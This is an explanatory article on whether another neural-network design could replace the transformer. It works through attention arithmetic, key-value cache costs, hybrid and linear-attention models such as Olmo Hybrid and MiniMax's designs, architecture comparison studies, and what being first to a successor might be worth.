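# Whether a new architecture could replace the transformer, and what its first developer would gain

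## What a transformer is, and what it would mean to replace it or to be first

A transformer is a neural network design for processing sequences, especially text. Eight researchers working at Google published it in 2017 for machine translation, and GPT models and most other large language models now use it. Researchers disagree about whether another design will replace it. Some expect the transformer to last and steadily improve. Others point to hybrid models, which already replace most of the transformer's characteristic operation, attention, with one that needs less computation. Still others doubt that any new network will be enough and want machines to learn in a different way.

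People also disagree about what the first group to train a successor would gain. Guesses range from control over the world's future, to a lead of some months, to very little for a group without large amounts of computing power. Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "replace" and "advantage", and both depend on how a transformer works.

A neural network's architecture is its design, meaning which operations it applies to its input and in what order. The architecture doesn't include the network's size, training data or training method, so two systems can share an architecture and still differ greatly in ability.

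### How a GPT model produces text

A GPT model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a list of about 37,000 tokens for translating English into German. The network holds a vector for each token on the list, which is a row of numbers (512 in the paper's base model) learned in training. It also adds numbers that encode each token's position, because its main operation would otherwise ignore word order.

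The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the 2017 base model. In each layer, self-attention lets each token's vector take in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token on the list. Software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

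Training uses the same prediction task. The network assigns probabilities to the next token at every position in a passage of existing text. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The 2017 model had two stacks, one for the source sentence and one for the translation. GPT models have only the second kind, which continues a text from left to right.

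### Self-attention on three tokens

The formula for self-attention is short:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers to get three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds one score for every pair of tokens, and the score is high where one token's query points in the same direction as another's key. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for each token is the average of the values under those weights.

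This example uses the text "the cat slept" and vectors of only two numbers, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 1.41. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| slept | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

To update "slept", the transformer multiplies its query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. The scores are 0 for "the", 4 for "cat" and 2 for "slept". Dividing these by 1.41 gives 0, 2.83 and 1.41. Raising $e$ to those powers gives 1, 16.9 and 4.1, and dividing by their total of 22.0 gives weights of 4.5%, 76.8% and 18.7%. The new vector for "slept" is 0.045 × (1, 0) + 0.768 × (0, 1) + 0.187 × (1, 1), or about (0.23, 0.95). Most of its information now comes from "cat", which is useful when the next token has to fit a sleeping cat.

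The same sum for "cat" covers only "the" and "cat", with weights of 33% and 67%, and "the" gives all its weight to itself. A mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Without the mask, the network could during training look up the token it is supposed to predict.

Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because the scores tend to grow with the length of the vectors. They suspected that very large scores would make the training signal through softmax almost vanish. Their base model runs eight of these calculations, called "heads", side by side in each layer. Each head has its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relations between words.

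### Why long texts are expensive

Three tokens give six permitted pairs to score: one for "the", two for "cat" and three for "slept". In general, $n$ tokens give $n(n+1)/2$ pairs. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million scores, and one of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many scores. Every head in every layer computes its own set of scores. The computation in the feed-forward part of each layer grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

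In 2017 this hardly mattered. According to the paper, a self-attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 \cdot d$ operations and an older recurrent layer takes $n \cdot d^2$, where $d$ is now the length of a token's full vector. Self-attention takes fewer operations when the text has fewer tokens than the vector has numbers, which is usually true of single sentences for translation. The ratio of self-attention's operations to the recurrent layer's is $n/d$. For vectors of 512 numbers and a text of 100,000 tokens, self-attention takes nearly 200 times as many operations, ignoring constant factors. Most attempts to find a successor start from this ratio.

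Attention also uses memory. When a model writes, it compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then draws on their values. Those keys and values never change, because the mask stops later tokens from influencing earlier ones, so the software computes them once and stores them in what is called the key-value cache. This saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token, but the cache grows with each one.

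The machine-learning author Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, gives the cache's approximate size for one layer as the number of tokens × heads × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number. The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. In a realistic example from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a layer has 32 heads of 128 numbers, each number takes two bytes, and the text is about 32,000 tokens long. The cache then takes up 512 mebibytes for one layer and one text. A company that serves thousands of users at once needs this much memory for each of them.

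### What the transformer replaced

Before 2017 the standard language network was the recurrent model, usually a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary, called its state, with learned gates that control how much of the old state remains after each step. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) explains that in the classic translation system, one such network compressed the entire source sentence, whatever its length, into a single vector, and another generated the translation from it. Attention was first added to relieve this bottleneck by letting the second network draw on every intermediate state of the first. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which kept attention and dropped recurrence, mainly to speed up training. An LSTM cannot start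 on token 500 before it has finished token 499, so it leaves most of a graphics processor, a chip that does thousands of calculations at once, unused. A transformer in training has the whole passage available and processes all positions at once. The larger of the paper's two main models took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight processors. Because adding hardware now made training faster, far bigger models became practical.

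This advantage applies only to training, because a transformer still generates text one token at a time, as an LSTM does. Researchers have since found recurrent layers that can also be trained in parallel, mainly by simplifying how the state passes from one token to the next.

### Three sizes of change

"Replacing the transformer" can mean anything from a modified layer to a new theory of learning.

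The smallest change swaps one component and leaves the rest of the network alone. Developers do this routinely, and hardly anyone would call the result a new architecture. In grouped-query attention, for example, several heads share one set of keys and values. Using 8 sets instead of 32 reduces the 512 mebibytes in the example above to 128. A layer that also attends to only the latest 4,096 tokens needs just 16 mebibytes.

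A larger change replaces the whole network but keeps the task of predicting the next token. An example is a model made only of modern recurrent layers, with no attention. Its developers could train it on the same text as a transformer and compare the two directly using the same measure of success. A recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid keeps a state of about 1 mebibyte, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

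Hybrid models fall between these two, and people classify them differently. Merrill and colleagues write that their recurrent layers fit "seamlessly" into the transformer, but elsewhere in the same paper they speak of switching to "a fundamentally different architecture". Raschka regards some hybrids as transformers with recurrent parts and others as recurrent models with transformer parts, though he concedes that they could all go in one category. Someone who counts hybrids as component swaps will conclude that the transformer is thriving, while someone who counts them as new networks can conclude from the same models that it has been half replaced.

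The largest change is to the learning approach, which includes the architecture, the training objective and the way the system learns. Text diffusion is a mild example that already exists. Training replaces random tokens in a passage with blanks, and the model learns to restore them. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many at once over repeated passes. In Raschka's illustration, it needs 64 passes for an answer that would take an ordinary model 2,000 steps of one token each. Yet one such model, LLaDA, uses almost the same network as Llama 3, Meta's open-weight transformer, but without the mask that hides later tokens. So how a model learns can change a good deal while its network barely changes. More ambitious proposals, such as systems that keep learning after training ends, would change both.

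### Three tests of replacement

Even after people agree on the size of the change, they can disagree about whether it has happened, because they apply different tests.

The equal-compute test compares how well two designs perform when trained with the same amount of computing power. The first transformer passed this test against recurrent models. On English-to-German translation, Vaswani and colleagues reported that the larger version of the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6 with the same estimated amount of computation, about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a seventh of that computation. One can also express such a result as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the old method's computing power would have to increase for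 it to match the new one.

A design passes the adoption test if the leading models use it. This is the test most people have in mind, but it is hard to apply because the developers of the leading closed models disclose little about how they are built. In late 2025, Raschka classified GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 as transformers, but as an informed outsider he could not rule out unannounced recurrent layers.

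The obsolescence test is the most demanding, because it is met only when models of the old design are no longer worth using at all. A new design could train more efficiently in every comparison and be used for all the newest models, yet the old models might still run for years because they are cheap to run and good enough.

Olmo Hybrid shows how widely results can differ between the tests. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, trained a transformer with about 7 billion parameters, Olmo 3 7B, and then a near-copy in which recurrent layers replaced three of every four attention layers. The copy matched the original's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens and 49% less computation. The saving was 35% for predicting web text. These savings are compute-equivalent gains of about 2 and 1.5, so the design passes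 the equal-compute test. The comparison is unusually close, although the team made small changes to the training settings and tested only one model size at this scale.

Several developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team, had released hybrids by the time the paper came out, but Merrill and colleagues write that the field had not agreed on whether the benefits justify the cost and risk of switching.

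The design fails the obsolescence test. After a second stage of training, the hybrid led in all the main groups of tasks, but the older model, Olmo 3, scored slightly higher on two tests that the team had held back during development (17.8 against 17.7 on programming problems, and 23.8 against 23.7 on mathematics problems). Somebody who already runs Olmo 3 for that kind of work has no reason to stop using it.

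### Being first, and being dominant

The idea of a first-mover advantage comes from research on business strategy. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed studies of pioneering firms and found three main advantages. A pioneer can gain technological leadership, through accumulated experience or success in a patent or research race. It can acquire scarce assets before its rivals do, and its customers may face costs if they switch to a later brand. For a lab with a new architecture, the equivalents would be know-how about training it, chips and researchers secured before rivals could get them, and customers whose software depends on its models.

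The review also listed four disadvantages of being first, each of which benefits later entrants. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's investments. They can wait until it is clear which technology works and what buyers want. A later shift in technology can give them a new chance to enter the market, and the pioneer may be too committed to its existing methods to adapt.

Lieberman's 2010 encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* defines the term as the benefit a firm gains from entering a new market early. That benefit is profit, though many studies measure market share or survival because the data are easier to get. The entry adds network effects to the sources of advantage, because users may prefer a product that other people use. It also warns that early entry may not be the cause of a pioneer's success, since the firm's existing capability may explain both.

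Whether pioneers have an advantage depends heavily on how it is measured. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, a 2003 paper by William Boulding and Markus Christen, confirmed that pioneers tend to win customers but found an even larger disadvantage in their costs, so that being first to market lowered long-term profit on average. Earlier researchers had also often mistaken followers for pioneers, because nearly half of the actual pioneers had failed and been forgotten, according to a 1993 study by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis described in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. In the same article, Lieberman concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". These findings concern markets for ordinary goods and services, so they apply to AI only by analogy, but they are a good reason not to assume that being first means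 being ahead.

By this definition, a first mover must enter a market, so a group that invents an architecture but never builds a product from it does not qualify. The market must also be new, but a better language model would at first sell to people who already buy language models. That looks more like a new generation of an existing product. According to the encyclopedia entry, established firms tend to play a larger part from the start in such cases.

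Decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as a technological lead sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (definition partly quoted in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, 2017), and argues that the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people might gain one. The holder could be a company, a government or an AI system. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder may also have to be safe from attack.

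A first-mover advantage comes in degrees, can fade within months and leaves rivals in business, whereas a decisive strategic advantage is a threshold past which its holder could end the competition. Either can exist without the other. A lab could invent a successor to the transformer, earn several billion dollars from it before its rivals caught up, and never come close to being able to dominate anyone. A government with far more computing power could also copy the design a year later and cross Bostrom's threshold without having been first.

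## The view that the transformer will last

People who expect the transformer to last argue that a rival must beat it by a wide margin, at full size and on chips that suit the transformer, and that some lab must be willing to risk an expensive training run on the rival. They rarely claim that the transformer is the best possible design.

### Rival designs mostly reach parity

Since 2017 researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the transformer and several complete alternatives, including the recurrent designs RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba. Many of them perform about as well as a transformer of the same size, and few do much better. If very different networks perform about equally well after training on the same text with the same computing power, then the text and the computing power probably determine how well they perform, and a better design would add little.

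The standard reference for this pattern is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, in which Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google (2021) rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes in one codebase. Their baseline transformer had 223 million parameters. They gave nearly every variant about the same number of parameters or amount of computation, and trained it on about 34 billion tokens of web text. They kept the training settings almost unchanged because they thought a truly useful change should work without special tuning. The table gives six of their results. The error measures how badly a model predicts missing words in text it has not seen, so lower is better.

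| Design | What it changes | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline transformer | – | 223 million | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU | the formula inside the feed-forward network | 223 million | 1.789 |
| Switch Transformer | many feed-forward networks, with only some active for each token | 1,100 million | 1.758 |
| Funnel Transformer | shortens the text on its way through the layers | 223 million | 1.918 |
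| Dynamic convolution | averages nearby tokens instead of using self-attention | 257 million | 2.047 |
| Universal Transformer | applies the same layer repeatedly | 84 million | 2.053 |

Most changes left the model no better or made it worse. Those that helped were mostly minor changes, added parameters or computation, or had been developed in the same codebase, which suggests that some gains depend on details of the software. To check whether it had built the other designs badly, the team asked the creators of 12 changes to review the code, and the six who replied all confirmed it. The team then tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. The best cut the error early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the baseline's 2.182 at the same point.

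In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times to see how much its score varied by chance. Seven changes fell within that range, six did worse and six did better. Testing 19 changes will produce some gains by chance, and only two of the six remained after a statistical correction for this. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, sets below-average attention weights to exactly zero. It raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%.

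These results are more consistent with a slowly improving transformer than with an unchanging one. The Tencent baseline already contained SwiGLU, which had helped in 2021. All seven of the promising changes that completed training at 3 billion parameters also beat the baseline at that size, though by less than two percentage points and in one run each. Some of the changes that failed may also help in much larger models, where their inventors had reported gains.

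Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out state space models and linear attention, so their study provides little evidence about complete rivals to the transformer. How those rivals compare depends heavily on model size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, and found that the ranking of the designs changed with size. At about 17 million parameters, a network of lightweight convolutions, which mix nearby tokens with fixed weights, had an error of 2.50 against the transformer's 2.47. At the largest size, its error was 1.75 against 1.49, even though it used more computation. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, had a slightly lower error than the ordinary transformer at the small size (2.45) but a higher one at the largest (1.55).

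The team also fitted a line to each design's results, and a steeper slope meant that added computation brought more improvement. The transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54. The Evolved Transformer had 0.44, the lightweight convolutions 0.32, and Performer, an early form of linear attention, 0.25. Tay and colleagues concluded that a lab should be cautious about using a design that drastically changes attention for an expensive run.

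That advice rests on old designs, and Performer's failure doesn't show how modern linear attention behaves. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer with six hybrids, three of which used modern recurrent layers. On short texts, all seven had almost the same error curves. On long texts, some hybrids learned more slowly but approached the transformer's level with enough training. The largest models had only 0.66 billion parameters, so larger models could still differ.

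Qiao and colleagues then tested which layers in each hybrid handled distant text. When they limited the full-attention layers to about the latest 2,048 tokens, errors on long documents rose sharply. The same limit on the other layers had little effect, even on recurrent layers that could in principle have carried information from any distance. In these small models, at least, the recurrent layers supplemented full attention but did not replace it for handling distant text.

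Parity has exceptions, such as Olmo Hybrid's savings in computation, although that model kept a quarter of its attention layers.

A deeper objection accepts that the networks perform about equally but disputes the reason. Nearly all of them learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in similar text, so their shared limit may come from that training method. If so, the experiments show that a new network gains little under the present method, but not what a system that learned differently could do. To test this, someone would have to train a different kind of learner at a comparable scale, because another tie between two word predictors would fit either explanation.

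### The transformer fits the chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that some research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the methods for training deep networks by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time handled them badly. Those processors carried out instructions in sequence and moved data to and from memory along a single channel, while a neural network mostly needs to multiply large tables of numbers. Deep networks succeeded only after researchers in the 2000s began to train them on graphics processors, which were designed for video games and animation. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two cores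 and four graphics processors.

The transformer suits these chips well because it trains on all positions at once and its main operations, including the product $QK^{\top}$, are large matrix multiplications.

Chip makers then reinforce the advantage. According to Hooker, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so it made economic sense only if it stayed in use for more than three years. Designers therefore optimise chips for operations they expect to remain in use. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design with unusual operations, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but performed very poorly on the specialised chips that most AI researchers use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chip makers could similarly lock in the transformer when it is merely expedient, at the expense of other designs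 such as text diffusion.

None of this shows that the transformer is a better design. The same reasoning could have led an observer in 1990 to conclude that neural networks were a dead end. But a forecast of what labs will use depends mainly on how long the transformer's advantage lasts, not on whether it is deserved. The transformer could lose that advantage if chip makers support new operations, or if researchers rewrite a rival design so that it, too, consists mainly of large multiplications. Researchers have rewritten modern recurrent layers in this way.

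### Written reasoning makes up for a fixed number of layers

Critics also point to a limit that training cannot remove. A transformer with 30 layers performs 30 rounds of computation to produce each token, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. It works on all positions at once within a round, but each round needs the output of the previous one. This makes problems that require a long series of dependent steps difficult.

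In a shell game, for example, someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups many times, and the player must name the final cup. An LSTM can keep the ball's position in its state and update it at every swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately keeps no running record. It could instead merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, which would reduce 1,024 swaps to a single result in ten rounds. But longer games need more rounds, while the transformer's number of layers is fixed. Most theorists believe that no shortcut avoids this growth, although they have not proved it.

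The remedy is a chain of thought, which is text that the model writes before its answer. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next run, so the model passes through all its layers again and can build on its earlier result. In the shell game it can write down the ball's position after every swap, and no single run then has to do more than one step. If $f(x)$ is the token that the model produces after the text $x$, the process is

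$$f^{0}(x)=x,\qquad f^{k+1}(x)=f^{k}(x)\cdot f\big(f^{k}(x)\big)$$

where $k$ counts the tokens written so far and the dot means "add to the end".

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the amount this adds depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length, $n$.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
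|---|---|
| None | Not the shell game for every length, nor whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| In proportion to $\log n$ | Slightly more at most, and still not the route problem |
| In proportion to $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, including the shell game |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of $n$ |

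For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer in which each written token carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The construction needs an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered network. It shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, who found that a chain of thought lets a transformer with limited numerical precision and a constant number of layers solve step-by-step problems.

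So transformers can do this kind of reasoning if they can write tokens before answering, which refutes the strong form of the objection. But each token takes a run of the whole network, so a game of 1,000 swaps, at one token per swap, takes 1,000 runs before the answer. For the route problem, the number of tokens Merrill and Sabharwal's method writes grows with the square of the input length, so an input of 1,000 tokens could need on the order of a million. They consider the longest chains in the table "likely intractable in practice" for a large transformer.

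Long chains also increase the computation and memory that self-attention needs. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning after a text of 1,000 tokens raises the number of attention scores from about half a million to two million per head and layer, and it doubles the key-value cache. The remedy weakens the case that labs need a new architecture, but it also gives them more reason to want one that uses less computation and memory.

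### Labs have little reason to switch while scaling pays

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that new methods proved useful in the past when an old one could no longer efficiently turn more computing power into better results. Large language models still seem to improve with scale, so he argues that the leading labs don't need a replacement and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while labs try the proposals they already have, and then he expects progress to resume from where it stopped.

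This supports a forecast that the transformer will last for as long as scaling it works. But Alexander is arguing against people who find the limits of language models reassuring, and he thinks a successor could come within years.

A rough calculation illustrates the risk he mentions. Suppose a new design needs two-thirds of the usual computation, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5. A lab that tries it spends two-thirds of its normal budget, and if the run fails, it must spend the full budget on a transformer as well. On average, the lab saves money if the chance of failure is below one in three. With a gain of 2, that threshold rises to one in two. Lost months and the work of rewriting software lower both thresholds, and small trial runs help only if they reveal the problems that appear at full size.

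The same sum shows a gap in Alexander's argument. A lab that profits from scale also wants scale to be cheaper, so it can have a good reason to switch while the transformer is still improving. A stall would be a strong reason to look for another architecture, but a large and reliable saving might be reason enough.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax built its earlier models, MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, as hybrids that mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. In October 2025, it went back to full attention for M2. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, reports that all 62 layers use it, in the grouped-query form. M2 still differs greatly from the original 2017 transformer. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that M2 has 230 billion parameters but activates only 10 billion for each token, an approach similar to the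 Switch Transformer's.

Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, explains the choice in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The main reason was that the company's tests had been misleading. Its small hybrids and Text-01 looked as good as transformers on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. The team devised a new measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but nobody knew whether the measure would still work for even larger models or what other weaknesses it missed. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computing power, which the hybrid was meant to save.

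Sun's other reasons support Hooker's point about tools. Linear attention should in theory need less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but many linear designs spend so much time moving data to and from memory that the processor sits partly idle, even in training. They are also more sensitive to rounding, which makes it harder to store their state in fewer bytes. MiniMax would also have had to adapt two standard ways of saving time. One reuses stored results when a conversation continues from the same beginning, and the other uses little compute to draft several tokens for the main model to check. Sun thinks all of these problems look solvable.

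MiniMax also tried to convert a partly trained model so that some of its attention covered only a window of recent tokens. Performance dropped noticeably as texts grew longer. Sun's explanation is that certain attention heads learn early in training to fetch information from far back, and that later training can hardly move this ability elsewhere. This agrees with Qiao and colleagues' finding that full attention carries the long-range information. But Qiao and colleagues trained their hybrids with the mixed design from the start, and those models approached the transformer's level, so MiniMax's failed conversion is weak evidence against hybrids in general.

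The reasoning deficits are better evidence, because they appeared in a large model whose developer wanted the hybrid to work. But Sun publishes no scores for them, and they concern only one recurrent design, Lightning Attention, which fades old information at a fixed rate. Newer layers such as Gated DeltaNet vary the rate with the text and remove an outdated entry before writing a new one.

Sun did not present the decision as final. He expected attention that needs less computation to become more useful as texts grew longer and growth in computing power slowed, and the company soon acted on that expectation. According to *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), MiniMax's head of research and development, Skyler Miao, posted a diagram of "MiniMax Sparse Attention" on 26 May 2026. The claimed speed-ups at a million tokens were 9.7 times for reading the input and 15.6 times for writing the answer. Observers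 took the diagram as a preview of the next model, M3, and VentureBeat reported that M3 would have a new sparse attention mechanism.

These are the company's own figures, and they measure speed, not the reasoning that had worried Sun. Sparse attention still compares tokens directly but skips most of the comparisons, so it departs less from the transformer than the recurrent layers that MiniMax had dropped. Anyone who sees sparse attention as a change to one component of the transformer can still say that the architecture is lasting, but MiniMax's defence of full attention lasted only about seven months.

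## Mixed designs that replace most of the attention layers

MiniMax gave up its recurrent layers, but other developers have built large models that rely on such layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, both open-weight models from 2026, only one layer in four uses full attention. The other three carry a fixed-size summary from token to token.

People who expect hybrids to displace the transformer argue that recurrent layers and attention have opposite weaknesses, so a network with many recurrent layers and a few attention layers could outperform a transformer while using less compute.

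### How attention becomes a fixed-size state

Linear attention begins with a small change to the attention formula. Softmax forces a transformer to keep every key, because each new query needs a fresh set of weights over all of them. Without softmax, the weight of an earlier token is just its score, the product of its key and the current query. The output is then a sum that can be rearranged:

$$\sum_{s\le t} v_s\,(k_s^{\top}q_t)=\Big(\sum_{s\le t} v_s k_s^{\top}\Big)q_t=S_t\,q_t$$

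Here $k_s$ and $v_s$ are the key and value of token $s$, and $q_t$ is the query of the current token. Each product $v_sk_s^{\top}$ is a small table of numbers. Because the query is now outside the brackets, the network can add up these tables as it processes each token and discard the individual keys and values. The running total, $S_t$, is the state.

In the earlier example, "the cat slept", the three tables add up to

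$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this by the query for "slept", (2, 0), gives (2, 6). Dividing by the sum of the scores, which is 6, gives about (0.33, 1.00), not far from the (0.23, 0.95) that softmax produced. The state holds four numbers, and it would still hold four after a million tokens. Since each step only adds to the total, a processor can sum many stretches of a text in parallel and then combine the results. This is how these layers avoid the LSTM's slow training.

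The trouble is that nothing ever leaves the total. Later designs fix this by changing the update rule. Qiao and colleagues write three of them in a common form, shown here below plain linear attention:

| Layer | State update | What happens to old entries |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$ | They all stay |
| Lightning Attention | $S_t=\gamma S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$ | They fade at a fixed rate |
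| Mamba-2 | $S_t=\gamma_t S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$ | They fade at a rate that depends on the current token |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$ | They fade, and a new entry overwrites an old one with the same key |

Mamba-2 belongs to the state space models, which are derived differently but end up with nearly the same layer. They treat the state as a quantity that changes continuously over time, like the charge on a leaking capacitor. In the simplest case, a time step of length $\Delta$ multiplies the old state by $e^{-b\Delta}$, a number between 0 and 1. In the original Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, the current token sets $\Delta$. The network can therefore use a short step to keep its state almost intact through an unimportant word, and a long step to clear most of it when the subject changes.

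Gated DeltaNet has the most complicated rule in the table. The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the whole state. The identity matrix $I$ leaves the state unchanged, and the term $\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top}$ subtracts a fraction $\beta_t$ of what the state already holds under the current key. The last term writes the new value under that key, also scaled by $\beta_t$. The network computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ separately for each token and scales the keys to length 1.

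Suppose a text gives a door code as 4 and later changes it to 7, and the network produces the same key both times. Linear attention adds the values, so a query for the code returns 11. Gated DeltaNet with $\beta_t=1$ removes the 4 before writing the 7, so the query returns 7. If the state holds the full 4 and the update for the 7 uses $\beta_t=0.5$ with no fading, the query returns 5.5, halfway between 4 and 7.

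Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, replaces the single number $\alpha_t$ with a separate fading rate for each dimension of the key, so a layer can preserve some kinds of information while it clears others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). A single $\beta_t$ still controls the overwriting.

### What the fixed state saves

In the earlier example from Merrill and colleagues, a full-attention layer needed 512 mebibytes (MiB) for a text of about 32,000 tokens. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads, and each head's state is a table of 192 by 96 numbers, at two bytes per number:

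$$30\times 192\times 96\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 1.05\ \text{MiB}$$

The recurrent layer needs about 485 times less memory than a full-attention layer, and the ratio doubles whenever the text doubles in length. Olmo Hybrid as a whole saves much less, because the layers its team replaced already attended only to the latest 4,096 tokens. These made up three in four layers of Olmo 3, the transformer it copies. Each has 32 sets of keys and values and takes 64 MiB, so four consecutive layers of Olmo 3, including one with full attention that takes 512 MiB, need 512 + 3 × 64 = 704 MiB. The same four in Olmo Hybrid need about 483 MiB, because the remaining attention layer, which has 30 heads, still takes 480. This saves 31%, and the saving shrinks on longer texts, where the full-attention layers account for nearly all the memory in both models.

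Even so, the saving is useful. Some kinds of training require generating many long answers at once. For 1,024 answers of about 32,000 tokens each, Merrill and colleagues estimated that Olmo 3 would need 96 graphics processors and Olmo Hybrid would need 64.

### What it loses, and what attention lacks

A model can repeat any text exactly only if every possible text leaves it in a different state. A state with a fixed size of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, so beyond some length there are more texts than values and the model cannot distinguish all of them. In 2024, Samy Jelassi and colleagues demonstrated that transformers are better than recurrent models at repeating long sequences.

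One layer's state in Olmo Hybrid holds almost nine million bits, enough in principle to record about 500,000 tokens. Stored entries start to interfere with each other well before that limit. Two entries stay completely separate only if their keys are perpendicular, and a head whose keys have 96 numbers can have at most 96 perpendicular keys. Once the head stores more entries than that, reading one also retrieves parts of others.

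Tests of released models show how much this matters. Merrill and colleagues ran RULER, a set of tests in which a model must find and combine facts in a long text, on Olmo 3, Olmo Hybrid and Falcon Mamba. Falcon Mamba has no attention, but it has about as many parameters as the other two and was trained on about as much text.

| Length of text (tokens) | Falcon Mamba | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
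| 4,000 | 68.2 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 16,000 | 23.8 | 84.1 | 90.0 |
| 32,000 | 4.7 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| 64,000 | 0.0 | 67.8 | 85.0 |

Falcon Mamba uses the first version of Mamba and had different training data, so a newer recurrent model might do better, but these differences are unlikely to explain a score of zero. Some of Olmo Hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 came from removing the hybrid's explicit encoding of token positions when the team trained it on long texts. In a separate comparison where both models handled positions the same way, the hybrid still led by 76.9 to 70.9 at 64,000 tokens.

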